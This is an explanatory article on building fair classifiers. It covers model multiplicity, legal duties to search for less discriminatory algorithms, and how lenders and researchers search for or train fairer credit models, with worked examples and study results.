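# Building a fair classifier with and without searching many models

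## What a fair classifier is and why equally accurate models differ in fairness

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into two outcomes. Banks use classifiers to approve or deny loans, employers to shortlist or reject job applicants, and landlords to screen tenants. A fair classifier treats groups of people, such as men and women or Black and white applicants, about equally by some stated measure. Developers who want one often train many candidate models, measure the accuracy and fairness of each, and, among those that predict well, keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. This practice, called model search, can work only because many models can be equally accurate on the same task and still treat groups quite differently.

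### From features to a decision

A loan classifier starts from features, which are facts a lender holds about an applicant, such as income, existing debt, missed payments and years in the current job. The model combines them into a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A tree-based model applies many short series of yes-or-no questions (any missed payment in the last year? more than two years in the job?) and adds up the points from each series. In training, an algorithm chooses the weights or the questions so that the scores fit past borrowers' repayment records.

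To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores at or above it. If a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4, a loan to someone who repays with probability *p* has an expected profit of *p* − 4(1 − *p*). That is zero at *p* = 0.8, so a lender that cares only about profit would set the threshold there. The lender can change the threshold without retraining the model.

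A lending classifier makes an error when it approves someone who will default (a false approval, or false positive) or turns away someone who would have repaid (a false denial, or false negative). Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers cannot know a model's accuracy over every possible applicant and have to estimate it on the data they have. Lending data are incomplete because a bank seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

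### Measures of fairness

Fairness measures compare groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. The most common measures are based on the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable outcome.

The **selection-rate gap** is the difference between two groups' selection rates. The **adverse impact ratio** is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group, so a ratio of 1 means parity. The same lender can look quite different on the two measures. Approval rates of 90% and 86% have a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 0.96, while rates of 6% and 2% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.33.

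**Equalized odds** requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves. A model can satisfy equalized odds and still approve one group more often if a larger share of that group would repay.

These criteria can conflict, so a classifier is fair only by a chosen measure. When two groups repay at different rates, a classifier that tells repayers from defaulters better than chance cannot have both equal selection rates and equalized odds.

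### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A would repay, compared with 40 in group B. The lender has two models to choose from.

| | False approvals | False denials | Approved | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 15 | 5 | 70 | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
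| Model 1, group B | 5 | 15 | 30 | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 5 of 60 (8.3%) |
| Model 2, group A | 5 | 15 | 50 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Model 2, group B | 15 | 5 | 50 | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |

Each model makes 20 mistakes per group, so both are 80% accurate. But Model 1 approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points and an adverse impact ratio of 0.43. Model 2 approves half of each group. Under either model, the lender makes 100 loans, of which 80 are repaid and 20 default, so if the loans are of similar size, switching to Model 2 doesn't hurt its financial results.

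The number of approvals in a group equals the number of repayers, minus the false denials, plus the false approvals. Accuracy depends on the *sum* of the two kinds of mistake, while the selection rate depends on the *difference* between them. Replacing some false denials with the same number of false approvals therefore raises a group's selection rate without changing accuracy, and the reverse lowers it. A perfect model would have no mistakes to exchange and would approve exactly the repayers, 60 in one group and 40 in the other, so accuracy eventually limits how small the gap can get.

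Switching from Model 1 to Model 2 changes the decision for between 40 and 80 of the 200 applicants, depending on how far the two models' mistakes overlap. Model 2 denies loans to ten more repayers in group A and grants loans to ten more in group B. It also grants loans to ten more people in group B who will default, which may not benefit them.

Model 2 isn't fair by every measure either. It approves 87.5% of repayers in group B and 75% in group A, and 25% of defaulters in group B and 12.5% in group A, so it also fails equalized odds, this time to the advantage of group B. A model that met equalized odds at the same 80% accuracy would approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, or 56 approvals in group A and 44 in group B, a gap of 12 points. More generally, if *t* is the shared true positive rate and *f* the shared false positive rate, group A gets 60*t* + 40*f* approvals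 and group B gets 40*t* + 60*f*. The difference is 20(*t* − *f*), so equalized odds leaves a gap between these groups unless the model approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate.

### Model multiplicity

The existence of many models that are about equally accurate on a task but differ in their individual predictions goes by the name of model multiplicity. Leo Breiman, a statistician, called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give clashing accounts of one event, and *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) lists "under-specification" as a further name. A formal version appears in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026). Two models *h*₁ and *h*₂ exhibit multiplicity if

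$$\delta_i(h_1,h_2) \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every performance metric } i, \quad \text{and} \quad \delta^M(h_1,h_2) > \epsilon^M .$$

Here each δ measures how much the two models differ on a metric, each ε is a tolerance, and *M* is the other property being compared. Let the performance metric be accuracy, with a tolerance of one percentage point, and let *M* be the selection-rate gap, with a tolerance of five. Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate but their selection-rate gaps differ by 40 points, so they easily meet the definition. A larger accuracy tolerance gives a developer more models to choose from, so one who regards 80% and 79% as equally good has more options than one who insists on 80.0%.

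Multiplicity does not always show up as a difference in fairness. Black, Raghavan and Barocas separate its effects on individuals from its aggregate effects, and note that the individual effects often leave the aggregate unchanged. For example, two models can disagree about many applicants and still approve the same share of each group. Models can even agree on every applicant and differ only in how they reach their decisions. Black, Raghavan and Barocas cite two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every data point, so comparing selection rates would not distinguish them, even though one model's decisions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments.

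According to Black, Raghavan and Barocas, the different models come from the choices a developer makes after deciding what to predict, since each option at every choice leads to a different model.

- **Random seeds.** Many training algorithms begin from random numbers, such as the starting values of a neural network's parameters. The seed determines those numbers, and a new seed can lead the algorithm to a slightly different boundary between approval and denial.
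- **Data samples.** A model trained on one set of past borrowers will differ from a model trained on another set drawn from the same files.
- **Features.** One developer includes length of employment and another leaves it out.
- **Hyperparameters.** These are settings fixed before training, such as the number of trees or the strength of the penalty that keeps a model simple.
- **Model type.** A linear model and a collection of decision trees may reach the same accuracy and be wrong about different people.

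Some modelling choices seem more likely than others to change the gap between groups. A new random seed mostly changes the decisions for applicants who were already close to the threshold, and there is no obvious reason for those changes to favour one group. A new feature can affect the gap more. If many members of group B have thin credit files, a record of rent payments might help distinguish those who would repay from those who would default, while adding little for group A. False denials in group B would then fall.

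Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that multiplicity may grow as models improve. They compare a model with a straight boundary, which is about 75% accurate, with a more complex one that reaches 92% on the same data by bending its boundary around the points. A small change in training can shift the bent boundary in more places, so more applicants could get a different decision. However, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so two models with 92% accuracy can differ on at most 16% of cases, compared with 50% for two models with 75% accuracy.

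Developers usually select models for accuracy alone. Black, Raghavan and Barocas call this choice underspecified because many models meet the accuracy criterion, and a developer who never measures the gap is unlikely to pick the model with the smallest one. A lender that stops at Model 1 because it scores 80% has not chosen accuracy over fairness, since it never measured fairness.

### Why the law takes an interest

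United States law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Under the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, a credit-scoring system may use age but no other protected attribute. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) summarises the three-step test for disparate impact. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate effect, the business offers a legitimate justification, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that serves the same need with less disparity. The paper calls an alternative model of this kind a less discriminatory algorithm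 (LDA) and argues that firms should have a duty to look for one. Model 2 is an LDA for a lender that uses Model 1. The test now applies more narrowly. The law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the bureau eliminated it from Regulation B, the federal credit regulation, with effect from July 21, 2026.

### Finding or constructing the fairer model

A lender cannot place a model's mistakes by hand, as the example did. There are more than 10⁴² ways to distribute 40 mistakes over 200 applicants. But a real model has to make all its decisions by applying a single rule to the applicants' features, and most of those distributions don't match any rule that would also work on new applicants. A training algorithm may therefore never produce Model 2.

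Black, Koepke and colleagues hold that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists, and that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one. But they concede that the *least* discriminatory model is hard to find and that nobody can guarantee a large reduction. Their claim is mainly that disparity can be reduced, so a model that narrows a gap from 40 points to 39 would satisfy it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) argues that whether companies should have to search depends on how much disparity they could remove by optimising over the whole set of about equally accurate models, compared with picking one of them without regard to fairness.

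Optimising for fairness is something researchers have worked on for years. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications on the subject and sorted the methods into three families:

- Pre-processing reduces bias by changing the training data.
- In-processing reduces bias by changing the training procedure.
- Post-processing reduces bias by changing the decisions of a finished model.

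In-processing is the largest family, with 212 publications against 123 for pre-processing and 56 for post-processing (some publications count more than once). Methods in all three families usually aim to reduce the disparity. In a plain search, the developer instead trains models for accuracy, measures their disparity afterwards, and hopes that one of them has a low disparity. Must a developer find a model like Model 2 by trial, or can they construct one?

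## How lenders look for a fairer model, and why they search

Lenders usually look for a fairer model by removing one feature at a time from the model they already have and checking whether the gap between groups narrows. Only a few train thousands of candidate models. Regulators keep their fair-lending examinations confidential, so much of the evidence comes from interviews. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how United States financial firms test their models for discrimination and what the firms do when they find it.

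Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and referrals. They interviewed no state regulators and nobody from a smaller institution, and participants may have described legally sensitive work more favourably than it deserves. When the paper reports that "most" participants relied on some method, it does not show what share of all lenders use it, which remains unknown.

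Participants at regulated lenders described a broadly similar routine. A fair-lending team rates each model by how directly it affects consumers. For the riskiest models, the team checks the features for protected attributes and close proxies, then compares outcomes between groups, often with the adverse impact ratio. Lenders generally don't collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so the team estimates it from surnames and addresses. If the disparity exceeds the firm's limit, the firm searches for a less discriminatory algorithm.

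### Drop-one analysis

Most participants named drop-one analysis as their main way to reduce disparity, and a former regulator said that companies tend to go no further. It has four steps:

1. Train the model on all its features and record its performance and adverse impact ratio.
2. Remove one feature, retrain the model on the rest, and record both figures again.
3. Put the feature back, remove the next one, and continue through the whole list.
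4. Among the versions that lose little performance, keep the one with the highest ratio.

Lenders often measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen repayer a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A lender with four features might get results like these (the numbers are invented):

| Version | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
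|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.800 | 0.75 |
| Without income | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Without existing debt | 0.770 | 0.80 |
| Without missed payments | 0.740 | 0.77 |
| Without years in current job | 0.798 | 0.79 |

Suppose the lender accepts a loss of up to 0.01 in AUC. Removing existing debt raises the ratio most but lowers AUC by more than that, so the lender removes years in current job instead, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.79.

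This works reasonably well for a small logistic regression, where each feature has a single weight, so a developer can see roughly what the feature contributes. Participants thought it fails for complex models. One who had worked as both an engineer and a regulator called it "an old school method", and another said the industry was moving away from it as machine learning spread.

One problem with drop-one analysis is that a model with hundreds of features usually has several that carry nearly the same information. If one feature records a borrower's average card balance and another the latest balance, a model retrained without the first can rely on the second, and neither its performance nor its gap changes much. The lender might have to remove both to see an effect, but the analysis removes only one feature at a time. A model with 652 features has 652 single removals and 212,226 pairs.

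Complex models also combine features, so years in current job might widen the gap only among applicants with thin credit files, while helping to predict repayment for everyone else. Removing the feature would reduce the gap but also make those predictions less accurate.

### The FinRegLab evaluation

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, worked with Stanford researchers to compare feature removal with more automated methods. For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), they recruited seven lending-technology companies and gave them identical credit models to work on. Five proposed fairer versions, and the researchers added their own method.

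The data came from a national credit bureau and covered more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency within two years. The main comparisons used a logistic regression with 44 features and XGBoost, a tree-based model, with 652. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants. They tested every proposal on held-out data, which nobody had used to build the models.

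Two companies recommended removing the features that contributed most to the disparity. Another recommended reweighting the training data, so that some past borrowers counted for more than others. The other three methods were more automated. One tried many combinations of features and hyperparameters without using group data, and someone else had to measure the disparity afterwards. The researchers' own method trained the model to minimise a mix of prediction error and disparity. The last, from a company, added adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that detects disparities.

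All three automated methods found fairer versions of the XGBoost model. The table shows the fairest version from each when the lender approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 20%. Blattner and colleagues don't say which method produced which result. The ratios are calculated from their rounded approval rates.

| | Black and Hispanic applicants approved | White applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Rise in false approval rate, Black and Hispanic applicants |
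|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 56% | 78% | 0.72 | – |
| Method A | 66% | 80% | 0.83 | 7 points |
| Method B | 67% | 78% | 0.86 | 8 points |
| Method C | 76% | 86% | 0.88 | 16 points |

Method C also raised the approval rate for white applicants by 8 points, so part of its higher adverse impact ratio came from lending more freely to everyone. All three methods approved more Black and Hispanic applicants who went on to default. In general, an increase of about 10 points in the adverse impact ratio came with a drop of about 2.5 points in AUC.

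Feature removal did much worse on the same model. One of the two proposals narrowed the gap but greatly reduced performance, and the other reduced performance without narrowing the gap. Reweighting changed almost nothing, possibly because the company supplied only four distinct weights. Removing features sometimes helped the logistic regression, but for that model the researchers had replaced the removed features with new ones, because the companies had recommended removing so many of the original 44.

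A separate test suggests that leave-one-out methods often misidentify the features that cause disparity. The researchers took a feature that a diagnostic tool had identified as a cause and reweighted the applicants so that both groups had the same distribution of it. They then checked whether this raised the adverse impact ratio more than doing the same with a random feature. It did 98% of the time for tools that used SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction, but only 19% of the time for tools that ignored a feature's importance to the model. Two of the three tools in the second group were leave-one-out methods, but they were cruder than the drop-one analysis lenders described because they altered the data without retraining the model.

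The evaluation may overstate how much an actual lender could gain. The starting models had not been through a fair-lending review and probably had larger disparities than models in use. The credit bureau also hid the names of some features, which made it harder for the companies to judge which ones to remove. But the improvements carried over to a second dataset, in which Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 30% of the pool instead of 20%.

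Only one of the three automated methods was a model search, and it kept group data out of training. The other two built fairness into training. All three reached broadly similar combinations of AUC and fairness, and none was best for every model and fairness measure. The evaluation is therefore good reason for lenders to abandon mechanical feature removal, but it doesn't show whether they should search or build fairness into training.

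### Searching thousands of models

A few participants described much larger searches. Their firms trained thousands of models with different design choices, then picked the fairest of those whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

An engineer at one firm called its search "semi-exhaustive". In principle it covered every design choice, but the firm's budget limited how many alternatives it could train. After each round, the developers measured the disparity and used the result as a reward to guide the next choice of features and hyperparameters. The engineer said this met the firm's need to show that it could not have done better. A search limited by budget can't show that, because a fairer model may be among those the firm never trained.

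### Why lenders search instead of training for fairness

At many of the firms, a separate fair-lending team tests models for discrimination using estimated race data that the modellers don't have. Firms do this to avoid disparate treatment, since a modeller who never sees a protected attribute can hardly put it into a model. They often read the law as barring group data from all of model development, though Black and colleagues disagree.

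With such a wall in place, the modellers can't train for fairness because they have no group data, and the fair-lending team can measure disparity but doesn't build the models. The easiest arrangement is for the modellers to produce alternatives and the fair-lending team to measure them. At some firms the modellers don't see the test results. One engineer said the fair-lending team would tell modellers to change a model without saying what was wrong with it, which led to a long back-and-forth. Another had argued for bringing fairness into model development, made little progress, and left the company partly for that reason.

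Blattner and colleagues asked companies to improve models for a new population, with and without group labels for it. To reach the same level of fairness, the automated methods lost 1 to 2 more points of AUC without the labels than with them. The companies could still use predictions of group membership, so the loss might be larger if they had no information about group membership at all.

Several participants were comfortable using group data to choose among finished models. The engineer who ran the semi-exhaustive search said lawyers and compliance staff approved it because the data wasn't used directly in training. However, choosing models by their group outcomes over thousands of rounds still lets group data shape the final model.

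A lawyer at another firm described a compromise that addresses this worry. Modellers there can use an automatic bias estimator, which reports some information about disparity without revealing anyone's race. The firm limits how many times they can run it because, the lawyer explained, a modeller with 150 runs could begin to infer the demographic information. Another firm uses this kind of feedback to guide its whole search.

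Participants said regulators had not prescribed a search method or said how much performance a lender should give up for a fairer model. One participant wasn't sure they had seen any two institutions test for bias and search for alternatives in the same way. Some firms used this freedom to try newer methods, including adversarial debiasing. Others stayed with drop-one analysis because examiners had accepted it before, and switching might suggest that it had been inadequate.

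Examiners expected to see a search. Federal regulators can inspect a lender's practices without waiting for a complaint, and participants worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. One lawyer said the firm documented its searches carefully, mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. A typical file describes the model and its variables, reports the test results, and explains why the firm rejected any viable alternative. Drop-one analysis suits such a file because it produces a complete list of features with a result for each, even if none of the results helps anyone get a loan. A participant who had worked in regulation saw a large difference between firms that wanted to demonstrate effort and firms that wanted a fairer model.

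Some firms do even less. A lawyer at one bank said the bank often skipped statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change. These interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B. If examinations were the main reason for searching, some lenders may now search less.

### How much performance to give up

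A lender that finds a fairer model may not use it. According to Black and colleagues, the business side makes the decision with advice from the fair-lending team. It also sets the accuracy tolerance, which is the loss of predictive performance that the firm will accept for a fairer model. Firms nearly always set this tolerance case by case. Some measure the loss in AUC, some in accuracy, and others forecast it in dollars.

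Another common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference, across all score thresholds, between the share of repayers and the share of defaulters who score above the threshold. One participant said that some modellers whose baseline model had a KS of 0.5 would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. A former regulator knew of several companies that tolerated no loss of performance and defended this by pointing to their profits.

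Fair-lending staff considered this inconsistent. A vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. The vendor argued that if a loss of that size doesn't matter for the safety of the business, it shouldn't rule out a fairer model. The comparison has some force but isn't exact, because lenders tolerate the slip to avoid the expense of retraining and may still prefer to start from the most accurate model available.

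How much performance loss a lender tolerates can determine the outcome of a search before it begins. A fairer model that loses 2.5 points of AUC, as in the FinRegLab evaluation, fails a 1–2% tolerance, although a model with a smaller gain in fairness might pass. Under zero tolerance, a firm can use only alternatives that perform at least as well as its current model. Developers usually chose that model because it performed best, so most alternatives will measure slightly worse.

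### The Upstart monitorship

One public dispute of this kind involved Upstart, a lending platform whose model uses unconventional data, including borrowers' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that such data could disadvantage graduates of colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed the findings but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The CFPB separately required Upstart to research approaches that might produce less discriminatory models.

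Relman Colfax, the monitor of Upstart's lending model, looked for an alternative model whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. In its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), it found that the ratio for approvals of Black applicants was below that level. It then tuned hyperparameters and used an optimisation algorithm to try different combinations of variables. An acceptable alternative could not perform meaningfully worse than Upstart's model and could not create or worsen significant disparities for another group.

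The search produced a model that the monitor thought would probably have been viable. But Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the method to future versions instead of adopting that alternative.

The monitor and Upstart never agreed on what "meaningfully worse" meant. Because a model's measured performance is only an estimate, the monitor calculated a range in which the performance of Upstart's model was likely to fall, called the "Uncertainty Interval". It presumed that any alternative model inside this range would serve the business equally well. Upstart instead compared the two models' performance directly.

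These approaches can lead to opposite answers. In an invented example, the current model classifies 8,000 of 10,000 past loans correctly, and a fairer alternative classifies 7,950 correctly. The current model's accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79.2% to 80.8%. The alternative's accuracy is 79.5%, which is inside that interval, so the alternative would pass a test like the monitor's.

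Now suppose the models disagree about only 250 loans, and the current model is right about 150 of them while the alternative is right about 100. The models make the same decision on the other 9,750 loans, so those loans don't help show which model is better. A lead of 150 to 100 is unlikely to be luck. The difference in accuracy is half a percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 points, so a direct comparison would show that the alternative is worse.

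Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model did better on past loans. But a lender also cares about future loans, and a half-point lead might disappear if the economy or the mix of applicants changes. The monitor argued that Upstart's metric left out important uncertainty of this kind. Still, an alternative that falls inside the current model's interval isn't necessarily as good, and a lender that accepted a small loss at every update could end up with a large total loss.

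Upstart argued that the monitor's standard would damage its business, which depends on lenders and investors who care a great deal about accurate predictions. The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that the parties remained at an impasse. The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, no matter how thoroughly they search.

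Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. It also said it had developed a more effective search based on adversarial debiasing, though the monitor did not validate this technique. Because of the operating costs, Upstart planned to use the new search for disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and generally to keep to a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. In the parties' joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), an Upstart executive said that the company's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives.

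### Evidence from outside lending

There is much less evidence about other industries. One person Black and colleagues interviewed had worked in insurance, had not seen regular bias testing there, and believed insurers would test only if the law required it. A lawyer added that a firm with no legal duty to test could increase its legal risk by testing, presumably because it would then have a record of any disparity it found. Earlier research that the interviewers cite also found that firms not covered by fair-lending law don't always have a team responsible for this work.

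Employment law gives firms less reason to keep records of their searches, because the federal agency that enforces it relies almost entirely on complaints from individuals and doesn't routinely examine employers' models. This fits the lenders' explanation that they search because examiners expect it. It doesn't show how developers in hiring, housing or insurance look for a fairer model when they do look, or whether they too prefer searching to training for fairness.

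## What retraining many models gains and costs, and when to stop

Written out as an algorithm, a model search has six steps:

1. Set an accuracy floor, usually the accuracy of the current model minus the accuracy tolerance.
2. Change something about the training, such as the random seed, the sample of past borrowers, a hyperparameter or the type of model.
3. Train a model.
4. Measure its accuracy on validation data, which the developer keeps out of training and uses to compare models. Discard the model if it falls below the floor.
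5. Measure the model's selection-rate gap on the same data. If the gap is the smallest so far, this model becomes the new best.
6. Return to step 2, or stop.

The developer should then test the winner on held-out data, because the smallest of many measured gaps is partly luck.

Searches differ mainly in step 2. Random retraining repeats the same training procedure with a new seed or a new sample. A comparison across model types trains different kinds of model on the same data, such as a logistic regression and a set of decision trees. A guided search uses the results so far to choose the next settings. Drop-one analysis follows the same pattern but stops after each feature has been dropped once.

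### Retraining at random

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested random retraining on the Adult dataset, a census extract used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their main example used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained 10,000 forests, each on a fresh random sample of the training data. In each simulated search, they drew up to 100 of these forests, picked the one with the smallest gap on validation data, and measured its gap again on test data. They ran 2,000 searches for each number of forests drawn.

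Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas plotted three results against the number of forests in the search. The gap on test data shrank as the search grew, and with 100 forests it was about 1 percentage point below the average forest's gap. Utility, which they defined as the true positive rate minus a multiple of the false positive rate, rose slightly, even though the search set no minimum accuracy. But the chance of picking the forest with the smallest gap on the test data fell to 37% with 100 forests. Picking at random would succeed 1% of the time, so the validation data helped a good deal, but most searches of that size still passed over a forest that turned out to be fairer. They conclude that it may be unwise to punish firms for having considered and rejected such a model.

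Other models gave different results on the same data. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models in the search.

| Model | What changed | Change in gap | Change in utility | Picked the model with the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
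| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

A single decision tree can change a lot when a few training cases change, so a search has a wide range of trees to choose from. A forest averages out much of that variation, so a search has less to gain. Retraining with new random seeds produced the smallest gains. The logistic regression lost a significant amount of utility, and a developer with a strict minimum for accuracy might have had to reject the model the search selected.

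On German Credit, a much smaller dataset whose models had small gaps to begin with, no search reduced the gap significantly. The searches picked the model with the smallest test gap between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random pick would.

### Diminishing returns

The first few models in a random search bring most of the improvement. Suppose a lender can measure its models' true gaps exactly, and the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1 point.

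| Models trained | Expected smallest gap | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 points | – |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

Each row takes ten times as much training as the one before and reduces the gap by less. The expected smallest gap among *n* models is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and for large *n* that multiple grows only about as fast as √(2 ln *n*). A model with no gap would be ten standard deviations below the mean, so the lender would need to train more than 10²³ models, on average, to get one.

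These numbers are realistic for at least one kind of model. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) retrained logistic regressions on the Adult data thousands of times. The average gap between white people and everyone else was 9.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

A developer can do better by training more varied models than by training more of them. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 points instead of 1, the best of ten models would have an expected gap of 6.9 points, nearly as small as the best of 1,000 in the original. Lowering the average gap would help even more, because it would reduce the expected gap of every model.

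### Comparing types of model

One way to lower the average is to switch to another type of model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) call this a horizontal search, and they call tuning a single type a vertical search. Most of the researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation. They trained five common types of model on US mortgage applications from 2021, using settings from an earlier study instead of tuning each one.

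The models differed widely on equal opportunity, which requires that creditworthy applicants in each group have the same chance of approval. The gap between white and Black applicants was 5 points for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies applicants by the outcomes of the most similar past cases, and 6 for logistic regression. It was 11 for a decision tree, 14 for naive Bayes (a simple model that treats features as independent) and 24 for a random forest. The order nearly reversed on positive predictive parity, which compares how often the models' predictions come true in each group. The random forest's gap was 3 points, and the others' were 14 to 19.

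The random forest was also the most accurate model, with a median accuracy just above 67%, so these results don't show that a lender could give it up without losing accuracy. Samad and colleagues then simulated a single lender with $1 billion to lend, assuming that every loan approved in the data was repaid and every loan denied would have defaulted. A random forest without race as a feature produced the highest expected loan value but denied more Black applicants. Naive Bayes with race as a feature had the lowest denial rate for Black applicants, but Regulation B doesn't allow a lender to score applicants by race.

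The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Selecting For Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a poster about the same project, credits Wells Fargo with supporting the research and presents horizontal search as a way to find fairer models without heavy computation. Training five models does take less computation than training 5,000. But with only one group of settings per model type, it is hard to tell whether the type or the settings caused a difference between models.

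Hays and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their retraining experiments produced thousands of models of each type. The experiments used the Adult data, employment data from Alabama and mortgage data from New York. Each cell in the table gives the average gap, its standard deviation in brackets, and the average accuracy.

| | Adult income | Alabama employment | New York mortgages |
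|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0), 82.4% | 7.3 (1.5), 78.0% | 30.0 (2.1), 73.4% |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3), 81.8% | 3.2 (1.4), 81.0% | 19.2 (5.2), 74.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3), 82.1% | 6.3 (1.3), 80.8% | 19.4 (1.3), 78.0% |

On the mortgage data, switching from logistic regression to gradient-boosted trees would on average cut the gap by 10.6 points and raise accuracy by 4.6 points. That reduction is about five standard deviations of the logistic regression's gap. If the gaps were normally distributed, matching it by only retraining the logistic regression would take millions of attempts.

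No model type was best everywhere. Gradient-boosted trees had the largest average gap on the Adult data, and forests had the smallest on all three datasets. But the forests were small and shallow and may have selected few people from any group, which alone keeps a gap in percentage points low. A developer should also check the adverse impact ratio before concluding that forests are fairer.

### Using earlier results to guide the search

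Developers already use software to tune hyperparameters for accuracy. In a guided search, the same software takes fairness into account when it scores a model or picks the next one to train.

*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. The team had more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, and wanted to catch as many fraudsters as possible while wrongly rejecting fewer than 5% of legitimate applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest wrongful rejection rate of any age group by the highest, so 100% meant that legitimate applicants in every age group were equally likely to be rejected.

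They scored each model by a weighted average of performance and fairness:

$$\text{score} = \alpha \times \text{performance} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{fairness}.$$

Cruz and colleagues then added this score to three existing tuning methods. Random search tries settings at random. TPE, a statistical method, concentrates on settings similar to those that have worked well. Hyperband saves computing by dropping weak candidates early. One of its rounds starts with 81 candidates trained on about 1% of the data, keeps the best third, triples the data, and repeats until one candidate remains, trained on the full dataset. For Hyperband, they also adjusted α automatically. If the models so far caught fraud well but treated age groups unequally, fairness counted for more in the next stage.

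The table shows averages over 15 runs on test data. Every method had the same training budget.

| Tuning method | Fraud caught, ordinary version | Fraud caught, fair version | Fairness, ordinary version | Fairness, fair version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1% | 62.6% | 45.0% | 68.6% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 59.2% | 33.7% | 80.0% |
| Hyperband, automatic α | 68.4% | 64.0% | 35.2% | 74.2% |

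With Hyperband, fairness rose by 111% and the share of fraud caught fell by 6%. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the fairer model would approve 411 more accounts a month for legitimate older applicants. A 6% loss would still be too much for the lenders described earlier, who accept 1–2%. The score set no minimum accuracy, so the search could select models that lost more performance than a business might allow.

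Among the ordinary versions, random search caught 0.3 points less fraud than Hyperband, but its models were about 10 points fairer. A firm that tunes only for performance can therefore treat people much less equally while catching almost no extra fraud.

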